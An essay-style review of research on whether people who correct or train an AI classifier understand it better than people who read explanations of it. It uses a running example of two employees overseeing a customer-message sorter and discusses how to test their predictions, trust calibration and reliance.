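# Do people who shape an AI's behavior understand it better than people who read explanations of it?

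## The question and the terms it needs

A person can get to know an artificial intelligence (AI) system by shaping it or by reading explanations of it. Shaping is any act that changes what the system does, such as labelling examples, correcting mistakes, writing rules or instructions, or demonstrating a task. An explanation reader studies accounts of what the system does and why, but cannot change it. The difference matters to anyone who chooses and prepares an overseer, the person who watches a deployed AI and stops or corrects it when it goes wrong.

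Suppose a company uses an AI to sort customer messages into folders for billing, faults and cancellations. Two employees, Ruth and Owen, will start overseeing it on Monday. On the Friday before, Ruth spends the morning correcting the system by moving misfiled messages to the right folder, and the system updates. Owen spends the same morning reading explanations of the system's decisions, such as a list of the words that sent a message to billing. On Monday a customer writes that the app charged her twice and now won't let her log in to cancel. The message could plausibly go to any of the three folders. Which of them can better predict where the system will put it? And which of them will know to check this message but not the routine ones?

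### Mental models and explanations

Ruth and Owen each finish the morning with a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, which are knowledge of how to use a system, from structural ones, which include how and why the system produces its outputs. Someone with only a functional model of a computer can write letters on it but wouldn't know how to diagnose it if it failed to turn on.

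The distinction matters when the system does something odd. Suppose the company's sorter works like EluciDebug, the prototype email sorter that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). It scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of past messages by a measure of how common the new message's words are in that folder. Leaving cancellations aside, say billing holds 80% of past messages and faults holds 20%. The word "login" makes up 1% of the words in billing and 3% of the words in faults. A message containing only "login" scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for billing and 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 for faults, so it goes to billing even though the word is three times as common in faults. An employee with a functional model knows to drag the message to the right folder. An employee with a structural model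 also knows that the billing folder's size caused the mistake, and can expect the same mistake on other short messages.

Kulesza and colleagues warned in 2012 that once people have built mental models, these can be surprisingly hard to change, even when people know of evidence against them.

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the system as a whole. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) sort local explanations by what they point to. A local explanation for the Monday message could point to the words that mattered ("charged twice"), some earlier messages that staff had filed under billing, or a higher-level concept such as a disputed payment. Global explanations are often rules that summarise the logic of the whole model.

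Owen's word lists are local. They explain why these forty messages went where they did, but he still has a good deal to work out about what the system does in general. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defense research agency DARPA, note that experiments on explanation tacitly leave participants to do some of the explaining themselves. They also see promise in prediction tests, in which people say what the AI will do on new cases and researchers compare their answers with what it does.

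### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving a message in the folder the system chose. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Ruth may distrust the sorter and still accept its choices because four hundred messages are waiting. Agreement with an AI does not prove reliance either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person whose answer matches the AI's may have reached it independently.

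Lee and See use the standard terms "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation when they did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so put the benefits of the machinery at risk.

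Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand, so the right general level of confidence isn't enough. Suppose the sorter gets 95% of billing messages right and 65% of cancellations, and the company receives equal numbers of each. An employee who expects it to be right 80% of the time on everything has the average right but will check billing too often and cancellations too seldom. The employee's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the different things the system does. They also ask for resolution, meaning that a large change in capability should produce a large change in trust. If an update cuts the sorter's accuracy on billing from 95% to 70% and the employee's confidence barely moves, resolution is poor. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, also emphasises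 that users need to recognise when reliability is low and adapt, whatever their average level of trust.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws a further condition from automation research, that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If Ruth trusts the sorter because she put a morning's work into it, her confidence might match its accuracy on Friday by luck. Nothing would then lower her confidence if the accuracy fell.

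### Ways of shaping an AI

Ruth's morning is a case of interactive machine learning, in which a person sees a model's output, gives feedback and sees the updated model, in repeated short cycles. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed that users train a classifier, view its results and correct them. Its tool, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning teach a program to pick out an object in an image, such as a hand. The user painted a few strokes on the hand and a few on the background, and the program divided the whole image into hand and background. The user then painted more strokes where the program was wrong, often along the edges. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates in such systems as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount.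 A person can therefore try something, see the effect and adjust the next attempt.

Much shaping is very different from Ruth's. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a product group might build a model. The owner of the problem writes guidelines and outsources the labelling of, say, 50,000 examples. A machine learning expert then picks an algorithm, and engineers adjust the inputs. One round typically takes weeks. A contractor who labels a few hundred of those examples has shaped the system as surely as Ruth has, but may never see what it does with them, and so would miss any benefit that comes from watching one's corrections take effect.

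Simard and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, wanted one person to be able to do more of the process. They used "machine teaching" for the study of how to make the people who build models more productive, and they defined a teacher as the person who transfers knowledge of a concept to a learning machine. Besides labelling, teachers select informative examples, state how labels relate to each other, supply features (the properties of a message that should count) and break a hard concept into simpler ones. Simard and colleagues thought this approach suited problems such as routing customer feedback about a start-up's new product to the right department, which is close to Ruth's job. They expected teachers to make mistakes and change their minds. For example, someone who teaches a program to recognise web pages about gardening may at first include botanical gardens and later exclude them.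 *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, describes an iterative process of this kind, designed for people without expertise in machine learning.

One of Simard's design goals is for teaching tools to shield the teacher from the learning algorithm, so that a person can build and debug a model without understanding how the algorithm works. If the tools succeed, Ruth could build an excellent sorter with only a limited structural model of it. The quality of what someone has built would then be weak evidence of how well they understand it.

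"Machine teaching" also has a mathematical meaning. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, uses the phrase for the problem of finding the best training set when the learning algorithm and the target model are both given. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate it with a program that has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every number below the cut-off is negative and every number above it positive. From randomly drawn examples, the program needs on the order of 1,000 to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above. In one general form, the teacher looks for the training set D that minimises

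‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η‖D‖₀

where θ* is the target model, θ̂ is the model the learner derives from D, ‖D‖₀ is the number of examples in D, and η is the cost of each example.

The teacher in this mathematics can be a program, and in the standard version it knows the learner's algorithm from the start, so it has nothing to find out by teaching. Questions about what people learn from shaping an AI belong to machine teaching in Simard's sense, in which a person builds a model. Still, the mathematics shows how Ruth could go wrong, because a correct label can produce a wrong model when the teacher does not know what the learner does with it. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a straight line through the origin using ridge regression, a common technique that shrinks the estimated slope towards zero. By their formula, to teach this learner a slope of 2 from a single example at x = 1, with a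 shrinkage weight of 1, the teacher must give y as 4. The true value, 2, would leave the learner with a slope of 1.

End-user programming is programming by people who are not professional programmers, including writing spreadsheet formulas, if-then rules and, more recently, prompts to a language model. If Ruth had written "send anything that mentions a double charge to billing", she would have been programming. Her rule states the behavior she wants, whereas a correction leaves the system to infer it. A prompt is somewhere between the two, since a language model may respond to it in ways its writer did not intend. End-user programming and machine learning are not sharply separate. Simard and colleagues regard teaching a machine as a form of programming, with the learning algorithm as the compiler that turns labels and features into a working model. Kulesza and colleagues treat personalizing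 a learning system as debugging by its users.

The EluciDebug paper also has an example of two kinds of feedback within a single system. An engineer, Alice, wants her colleague Bob's emails about hockey to go to her sports folder. She can file one of them there and hope that the system picks up on the topic and not the sender. This is instance-level feedback, where the user gives the right answer for a case. Or she can tell the system that the word "hockey" counts towards sports, which is feature-level feedback, where the user specifies what evidence should matter.

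Alice can do this because EluciDebug shows her the words behind each decision and lets her adjust them, so she both teaches the system and reads its explanations. Ruth and Owen each do only one of these, which matches a division in the research. Teso and colleagues observe that work on explainable AI has traditionally treated people as "passive observers", while most work on interactive machine learning has not explicitly considered explanations.

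### Why shaping might teach more, and why it might mislead

We can hypothesize reasons why Ruth would understand the AI better than Owen. For example, she chooses her own tests, while Owen depends on whoever selected the decisions he reads about. If she suspects that the word "cancel" outweighs everything else in a message, she can correct a message that contains it and see whether similar ones move. In the mathematics of teaching, likewise, a teacher who does not know how strongly a learner shrinks its estimates can ask it for a prediction on a new item and infer the strength from the answer.

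Ruth also sees the effect of her correction, because she knows how the folders looked before and after it. Owen sees the system in only one state, so he has to imagine how it would respond to a change. Ruth has a reason to pay attention too, since a careless correction may put another message in the wrong folder, whereas Owen can skim an explanation and not be affected until Monday.

But the same morning's work could also mislead her. The system changes as she corrects it, so some of what she learned at nine o'clock may no longer be true by noon, whereas Owen's system stayed the same while he studied it. Her cases are also a skewed sample, because her task is to fix mistakes and she looks where they are. She could learn a lot about how the sorter fails without getting a good sense of how often it does. She may also grow attached to her work and judge the system more kindly because she improved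 it.

Or the two routes may teach different things. Teso and colleagues argue that a person who only corrects a model can reconstruct its logic only approximately, from changes in its behavior, and so struggles to predict which correction will help. If they are right, Ruth's morning should give her a usable functional model, and good explanations should bring Owen closer to a structural one. Ruth might then do better on the routine messages that make up most of Monday, while Owen might do better on the message about the double charge and the broken login, which resembles nothing either of them has seen.

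## How to test what a person understands about an AI

On Monday morning, before Ruth and Owen start work, the company could test them both by asking them to predict where the sorter will put each of forty new messages. The results would be easy to misread, because a person can score well without knowing anything about the sorter.

### Predicting new cases

Suppose the sorter files 80% of messages correctly. An experienced employee who has never seen it can work out the correct folder for each message, predict that the sorter will choose it, and be right 80% of the time. To find out what someone knows about the sorter itself, the company needs to include many messages that the sorter misfiles, and to count those separately. Here are invented results for a test with twenty messages of each kind:

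| | Correct predictions on 20 messages the sorter files correctly | Correct predictions on 20 messages it misfiles | Expected rate on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 19 | 8 | 84% |
| Owen | 16 | 11 | 75% |
| Someone who always names the correct folder | 20 | 0 | 80% |

Ruth and Owen both predict 27 of the 40 correctly. The last column weights the two counts by how often each kind of message arrives, so Ruth's figure is 0.8 × 19/20 + 0.2 × 8/20 = 0.84. On ordinary traffic, Owen would do worse than someone who assumes the sorter is always right. But he predicts more of the sorter's mistakes than Ruth does, which is useful for an overseer, whose job is to catch them.

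This baseline matters in real experiments too. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 people pictures of plates of food, told them what percentage of the food was fat, and gave them an explanation with every picture. Participants predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants predicted its answer correctly 64% of the time, so they would have done better by assuming that it was always right.

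The choice of cases also needs a clear rationale, as Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Messages nearly identical to those Ruth corrected on Friday would test her memory rather than her understanding. With only forty messages, someone who predicts 32 correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 65% and 90%, so the company shouldn't prefer one employee to the other because of a difference of two or three correct answers.

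### Changing the input and asking for reasons

People can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. For example, the sorter sends the earlier one-word message "login" to billing because the size of the billing folder outweighs the word. Ruth might predict this because she thinks "login" is a billing word, while Owen might predict it because he knows that the sorter picks the largest folder when a message contains little evidence.

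We can tell these beliefs apart by asking a counterfactual question, which is a question about what the system would do if the input changed. Suppose the message had been "login password", and "password" also makes up 1% of the words in billing and 3% of the words in faults. The scores become 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00008 for billing and 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00018 for faults, so the message moves to faults. Owen's belief gives him a reason to expect that change, but Ruth's does not.

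The tester has to guess in advance what people might wrongly believe about the AI, then choose changes for which different beliefs lead to different predictions. If the AI's output varies from run to run, as a language model's can, the tester also has to run each version several times and ask people to predict how often the output will change.

Asking people for their reasons can uncover beliefs that the tester didn't think of. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) argues that counting correct predictions isn't enough, because the count doesn't show which errors in a person's mental model caused the wrong predictions. The paper distinguishes three kinds of error: leaving out something that matters, including something that doesn't, and connecting things wrongly. For example, an employee might not know that folder size counts, might think that an angry tone counts, or might think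 that folder size matters most for long messages when it matters most for short ones.

Researchers can grade the reasons a person gives for an AI's decisions only if they know the correct ones. Schrills and Franke propose using a mock AI whose rules the researcher wrote. Participants would watch it classify invented patients, then pick from a list the conditions they think it uses and say whether each makes a diagnosis more or less likely. The researcher would count the conditions they identified correctly, the ones they missed and the effects on the diagnosis they got right. Schrills and Franke had not yet tested this method, and real AIs rarely have such a clear list of rules.

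For real systems, Hoffman and colleagues suggest comparing the person's account with an expert's. They break an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control into six statements, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Someone who gives three of the six has a completeness of 50%. The grader should count false statements separately, since a person could give all six and add several mistakes. It also helps if the grader doesn't know whether a teacher or a reader wrote the account.

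Grading people's reasons favors those who express themselves well, and the grades don't always agree with other measures. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one method. The order of the questions also matters, because people understand something better after explaining it to themselves. If Ruth has to justify each prediction before making the next, she learns during the test. A tester who wants to know what she had learned by Friday can collect all her predictions first and ask for her reasons afterwards.

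### Weighting answers by confidence

An overseer who is unsure about a case can look into it, but one who is sure and wrong will probably let it pass. Kulesza and colleagues took confidence into account in their 2012 study of a music recommender. They asked six multiple-choice questions, each of which described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four actions that might achieve it. A correct answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1. They multiplied this by a confidence from 1 to 4, based on how many of the options the person could rule out, and added up the results:

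score = Σ (correctness × confidence), summed over the six questions

The score runs from −24 (fully confident and always wrong) to +24 (fully confident and always right). Suppose Ruth and Owen answer six such questions about the sorter.

| Question | Ruth's answer and confidence | Ruth's points | Owen's answer and confidence | Owen's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 4 | +4 | right, 3 | +3 |
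| 2 | right, 4 | +4 | wrong, 1 | −1 |
| 3 | right, 3 | +3 | right, 3 | +3 |
| 4 | wrong, 4 | −4 | right, 2 | +2 |
| 5 | right, 3 | +3 | right, 3 | +3 |
| 6 | wrong, 4 | −4 | wrong, 1 | −1 |
| Total | | 6 | | 9 |

Both get four questions right, but Ruth is certain about the two she gets wrong, so she scores lower.

The total can also mislead. Someone who answered all six questions correctly with a confidence of 1 would score 6, the same as Ruth, although that person needs reassurance and Ruth needs correction. The number of correct answers is therefore worth reporting alongside the score. Kulesza and colleagues repeated their comparison without the confidence weights and got nearly identical results. A person who guesses among four options with a confidence of 1 would average −3 over six questions, not 0, because each guess gains a point a quarter of the time and loses one otherwise.

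The formula also rewards people for exaggerating their confidence. If a person has probability p of being right, their expected points on a question are confidence × (2p − 1). Anyone who knew this would claim a confidence of 4 whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong, and 1 otherwise. So the score suits research better than a test that someone's job depends on.

To answer these questions, a person must choose the action that would steer the system toward a goal. Ruth practiced that all Friday morning, and Owen never did it. A test with only such questions would favor her, even if he knew more about why the sorter makes its decisions.

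### Finding planted faults

Hoffman and colleagues also describe a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors the researcher has put into an explanation. Mueller and colleagues likewise think detecting bugs or oddities is a promising way to evaluate explainable AI. The company could adapt this task by taking forty of the sorter's decisions, changing the folder in twenty of them, and asking employees which ones were changed. Some of the changes should move a misfiled message into its correct folder. Otherwise employees could find the changes by looking for misfiled messages, which requires knowledge of customers rather than of the sorter.

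Flagging a planted fault is a hit, and flagging a genuine decision is a false alarm. Hits alone prove little, because someone who flags everything will catch every fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell faults from genuine decisions.

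Suppose Owen flags 18 of the 20 faults and 12 of the 20 genuine decisions. His d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.6) = 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. Ruth flags 14 faults and 2 genuine decisions, so hers is z(0.7) − z(0.1) = 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Owen catches more faults, but only because he flags so much. On the usual assumptions behind d′, if Ruth became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the faults as well, she would flag about 30% of the genuine decisions, half as many as Owen. A tester can lower her threshold with an instruction, whereas Owen would have to learn more about the sorter to match her. (If someone catches all the faults, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating the rate, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.)

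This test's main weakness is that it contains only the faults the tester thought of. Participants also know that faults are there, so they look harder than they normally would. And half of the test decisions are faulty, while real faults may be rare. If 10 of the next 1,000 decisions are faulty, at her test rates Ruth would catch 7 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Her d′ would be the same, but more than nine in ten of her flags would be mistaken, and her colleagues may stop taking them seriously.

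### Why self-ratings aren't enough

People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, so Ruth and Owen may overrate their understanding of the sorter if we simply ask them, although asking would be much easier than testing them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

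*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one proposed reason, which is that people mistake functional understanding for structural understanding. If Ruth rates her understanding highly on Monday, she may be accurately reporting that she knows how to correct the sorter. Owen, by contrast, may feel that he knows the sorter because its word lists are open in front of him. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The tester should close the lists unless Owen will have them at work.

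The illusion also appears when people read explanations of an AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave 107 people online a table of loan applications with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Participants first studied the estimates alone, then saw how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. They then took a test of eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants it would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Participants averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had read any explanations.

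Writing an explanation did not reliably reduce the overconfidence. A moderator supervised a second group of 40 people by video, and 48% of them lowered their rating after writing down how the AI worked. Only 25% of the online group did so, and that group's average rating didn't fall significantly until people saw their scores.

But a fall in self-ratings is weak evidence by itself. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms, so trying to explain something may make people humbler in general. They also note that people often rate themselves lower the second time even if nothing has happened in between. Chromik and colleagues had no group that rated itself repeatedly without a test, so some of the fall from 4.75 to 3.64 might have happened without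 one. The test scores are stronger evidence, since people who placed themselves above the middle of the scale scored barely better than guessing.

Self-ratings also failed to reflect performance in a second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people judged the food's fat content themselves with advice from the AI. Some explanations showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, while others listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants said they understood the AI equally well with both. But when its advice was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredients. The experiment measured decisions, not comprehension, so it doesn't prove that people understood the AI better with the similar plates. But a company that relied on self-ratings would have missed a large difference in how well people caught the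 AI's errors.

### Measuring trust and reliance

To test whether a person's trust is calibrated, the tester needs to measure it in the same units as the system's reliability. The simplest way is to ask, "Out of 100 messages like this one, how many will the sorter file correctly?" *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* suggests that asking about accuracy instead of trust loses little information. Its 418 participants rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions on how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

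The sorter gets 95% of billing messages and 65% of cancellations right, and the company receives equal numbers of each. Suppose Ruth estimates 90% and 60%, and Owen, who found the explanations convincing, estimates 95% and 90%. Ruth is 5 points too low on each kind of message. Owen is exactly right about billing but 25 points too high on cancellations, so he is off by 12.5 points on average. Ruth trusts the sorter less than Owen does, and less than it deserves, but her trust is better calibrated. A survey that measured only how much they trusted the sorter would have ranked Owen higher. As *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) points out, an explanation method could create high trust but lower appropriate trust.

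The tester should average the absolute errors, so that overestimates don't cancel underestimates. Otherwise an employee who expects 80% on everything would appear perfectly calibrated. The tester should measure the AI's actual accuracy on the kind of messages the employees will oversee, not on Friday's messages, because Ruth was looking for mistakes in those.

The company also has to count reliance case by case, because estimates don't show what people do with the system's output. Over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Suppose the sorter files 200 messages, half about billing and half about cancellations, and gets 160 right and 40 wrong. Ruth accepts 10 of the wrong decisions and rejects 20 of the right ones, so her over-reliance is 10/40, or 25%, and her under-reliance is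 20/160, or 12.5%. Owen accepts 30 of the wrong decisions and rejects 4 of the right ones, for rates of 75% and 2.5%. Owen makes 34 mistakes and Ruth makes 30, but Owen accepts three times as many wrong decisions. Which of them does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

The same calculation works for the food experiment. Every question had two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong must have given the AI's answer. With the similar plates, people accepted 37% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 22% of its right ones. With the ingredients, they accepted 52% and rejected 19%. They also reported more trust in the AI that listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44), so they missed fewer errors with the AI they trusted less.

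People who had no AI got only 46% of the questions right, so some of those who gave the AI's wrong answer would have given it anyway and were not relying on the AI in the strict sense. To identify them, the tester can ask for each person's own answer before showing the AI's. But this changes the behavior the tester wants to measure. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to decide first made more accurate final decisions. A comparison group without the AI avoids this problem, but it shows only how much people rely on the AI on average, not in which cases they rely on it.

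Their two experiments are also a reason to use more than a prediction test. When people had to predict the AI's answers, they scored 64% with both kinds of explanation. The explanations led to different results only when people made their own decisions. The researchers suspect that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI's answers but can skip them when making a decision. Owen may be able to predict what the sorter will do when asked, but not bother when four hundred messages are waiting.

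### Comparing teachers with readers fairly

If Ruth outscored Owen on every test, the company still couldn't conclude that teaching had caused the difference. It would need to assign many people at random to teach or read. Employees who volunteer to teach an AI may be more curious about technology, and would have scored higher whichever route they took. Dropouts can bring the same bias back. If correcting messages is tedious and the least interested teachers leave, the remaining teachers will look better than the readers. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge signs of such selective dropout in two of their experiments. The company should therefore report how many people left each group and, if it can, test them too.

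Both groups also need the same amount of time, or the test will favor the group that had more. Kulesza and colleagues gave the people who learned how their music recommender worked a 30-minute tutorial and everyone else 15 minutes, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra attention. Reading a word list takes seconds and correcting a message takes longer, so readers will probably spend less time with the system than teachers do if they can leave when they finish.

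Even in equal time, a reader may get through more messages than a teacher, and which messages people see can matter more than what they are told about the system. In the study of skin lesions, researchers varied both the introduction to the AI and the set of 15 cases. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. If teachers see mostly mistakes and readers see a random sample, the teachers may predict mistakes better and underestimate the sorter's accuracy, but neither result would be due to teaching.

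Researchers can fix both problems by pairing each teacher with a reader who studies explanations of the same messages, in the same order and for the same amount of time. A third group could watch a recording of the teacher's corrections and their effects. If the watchers did as well as the teachers, the benefit would come from seeing the system change, and the company could train overseers without letting them change it.

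Both people in each pair should also be tested on the same final system. If Ruth's corrections make the sorter more accurate, it becomes easier to predict for anyone who knows the correct folders, so testing her on the improved sorter and Owen on the original could overstate her understanding. Even on the same sorter, Ruth has an advantage if it has learned her own idea of where messages belong, because she can predict it by thinking about where she would file each message. The tester can check for this by asking her to file the test messages herself on another occasion. If her predictions match the sorter no better than her own filing does, there is no evidence that she learned anything about how it differs from her. Owen has an advantage if he reads explanations of only the finished sorter, since Ruth learned partly from versions that no longer exist. Giving him explanations of each version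 as it appeared would remove that advantage.

Finally, testing should begin only after both the participants and the sorter have stopped learning. If the sorter is still updating, the teachers may lose points for changes their own corrections caused. If participants find out their scores between tests, they learn from the first test before taking the second. One participant in a study by Chromik and colleagues said the procedure had helped him learn from his mistakes. So the company should freeze the sorter, leave the same gap between training and testing for everyone, and withhold the results until the last test is over.

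## What people learn from reading explanations

Owen spent Friday morning with word lists, but the company could have given him several other kinds of explanation. The table shows what each might look like for the customer who was charged twice and can't log in to cancel, assuming the sorter sends her message to billing.

| Form | What Owen would read |
|---|---|
| Highlighted evidence | "Charged" and "twice" counted towards billing, and "log in" counted towards faults. |
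| Rule | Messages containing "charged twice" almost always go to billing. |
| Example case | The sorter treated this message like an earlier one about a duplicate payment. |
| Smallest change | Without the word "twice", the message would have gone to faults. |
| Description of failures | The sorter gets only 65% of cancellations right. |
| A language model's own account | "The main complaint is a disputed payment, so I chose billing." |

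Researchers often produce highlights and rules by experimenting on the AI from outside. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a message, records the AI's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces those outputs. Anchor searches for a condition under which the output rarely changes. Both explanations are local, so they may help little with a very different case.

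A language model writes the account of its own reasoning the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the account matches the process that produced the answer. A fluent account is easy to believe, but a tester can check it with a counterfactual question. If the model wrote that the disputed payment decided its answer, Owen should expect it to move the message out of billing when the tester deletes the charge. If the message stays there, the account has misled him.

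### Predicting an AI after reading about it

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well 280 online workers could predict a program that answers questions about pictures. The program had quirks; for example, it might name the main color of the whole picture when asked about the color of a small object. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether the program would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 pictures were for practice and the last 50 were the test.

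Some workers were told after each practice prediction what the program had done. On the test, they predicted the program's exact answer correctly 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers who got no feedback. Part of this gain came from learning the program's usual answers, since always guessing its most common answer to the question would have scored 31%. When workers predicted whether the program would be right, feedback raised their accuracy from 63% to about 76%.

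Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Some workers saw bars showing the program's confidence in its top five answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw one of two kinds of heat map marking the parts of the picture that influenced the program. The bars may have contained too little information. A second program, trained to predict failures from the same five confidence levels, was right 61% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing success. A program that used one kind of heat map together with the question reached 73%, so those maps contained some useful information, but that program had far more than 50 examples to learn from. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

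The workers who improved could not change the program. They repeatedly made guesses and checked them. If Ruth predicts the sorter better than Owen on Monday, it may be because she spent Friday checking her expectations. Owen could do that too, without correcting any messages.

People who read an explanation of an AI's output usually see the case too, and they can learn from the case alone. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of cases. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. In one kind of test, students studied 16 cases with the AI's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made the same predictions again, so any improvement should have come from the explanations. In another kind, they predicted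 the AI's output on an altered version of a case, before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. The AI was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well by assuming it was right.

One AI judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tried LIME, Anchor, example cases, step-by-step changes that flip the output, and a combination of all four. They found two clear gains:

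- LIME improved predictions on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval: 2 to 20 points).
- Example cases improved predictions on altered cases by about 10 points, from an average of about 63% (1 to 18 points).

They made twenty comparisons of this kind, some overlapping, and we'd expect about one to look this convincing by chance, so even these gains need replication. But the intervals are too wide to rule out useful gains from the other methods. Students rated the combination well for how clearly it showed the AI's reasons, but it improved their predictions on income records by only 0.3 points.

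In one case where explanations failed, a review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the AI judged it positive. Students had to predict the AI's output if "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" come out positive. By that rule, the word was sufficient for a positive output, but students needed to know whether it was necessary. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that the change wouldn't matter. The output actually flipped to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

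LIME may have done better on income records because every record has the same few fields. Someone who learns how much education affects the prediction can apply that to the next record, while a word that mattered in one review may not appear in another. Owen's word lists have the same weakness when a customer describes a familiar problem in new words.

Example cases did well in another experiment too. *Proto-lm* (2023) describes a language model that bases its classifications on typical examples. People who saw those examples reproduced the model's outputs more often than a random baseline did.

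### Seeing the whole model

The company can show Owen all of an AI if it is simple enough, but even simple models quickly become hard to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, and then its output after a small change to the input. The more operations the model needed, the less accurate they were.

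In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two facts about each apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Participants saw either how much each fact added to the price or none of the model's workings. The model's price estimates were the same in almost every case, so any differences in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

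People who saw the workings of a model that estimated apartment prices from two facts were best at predicting its estimates. But when they then estimated the prices themselves, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of an eight-fact model followed theirs. Following it more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

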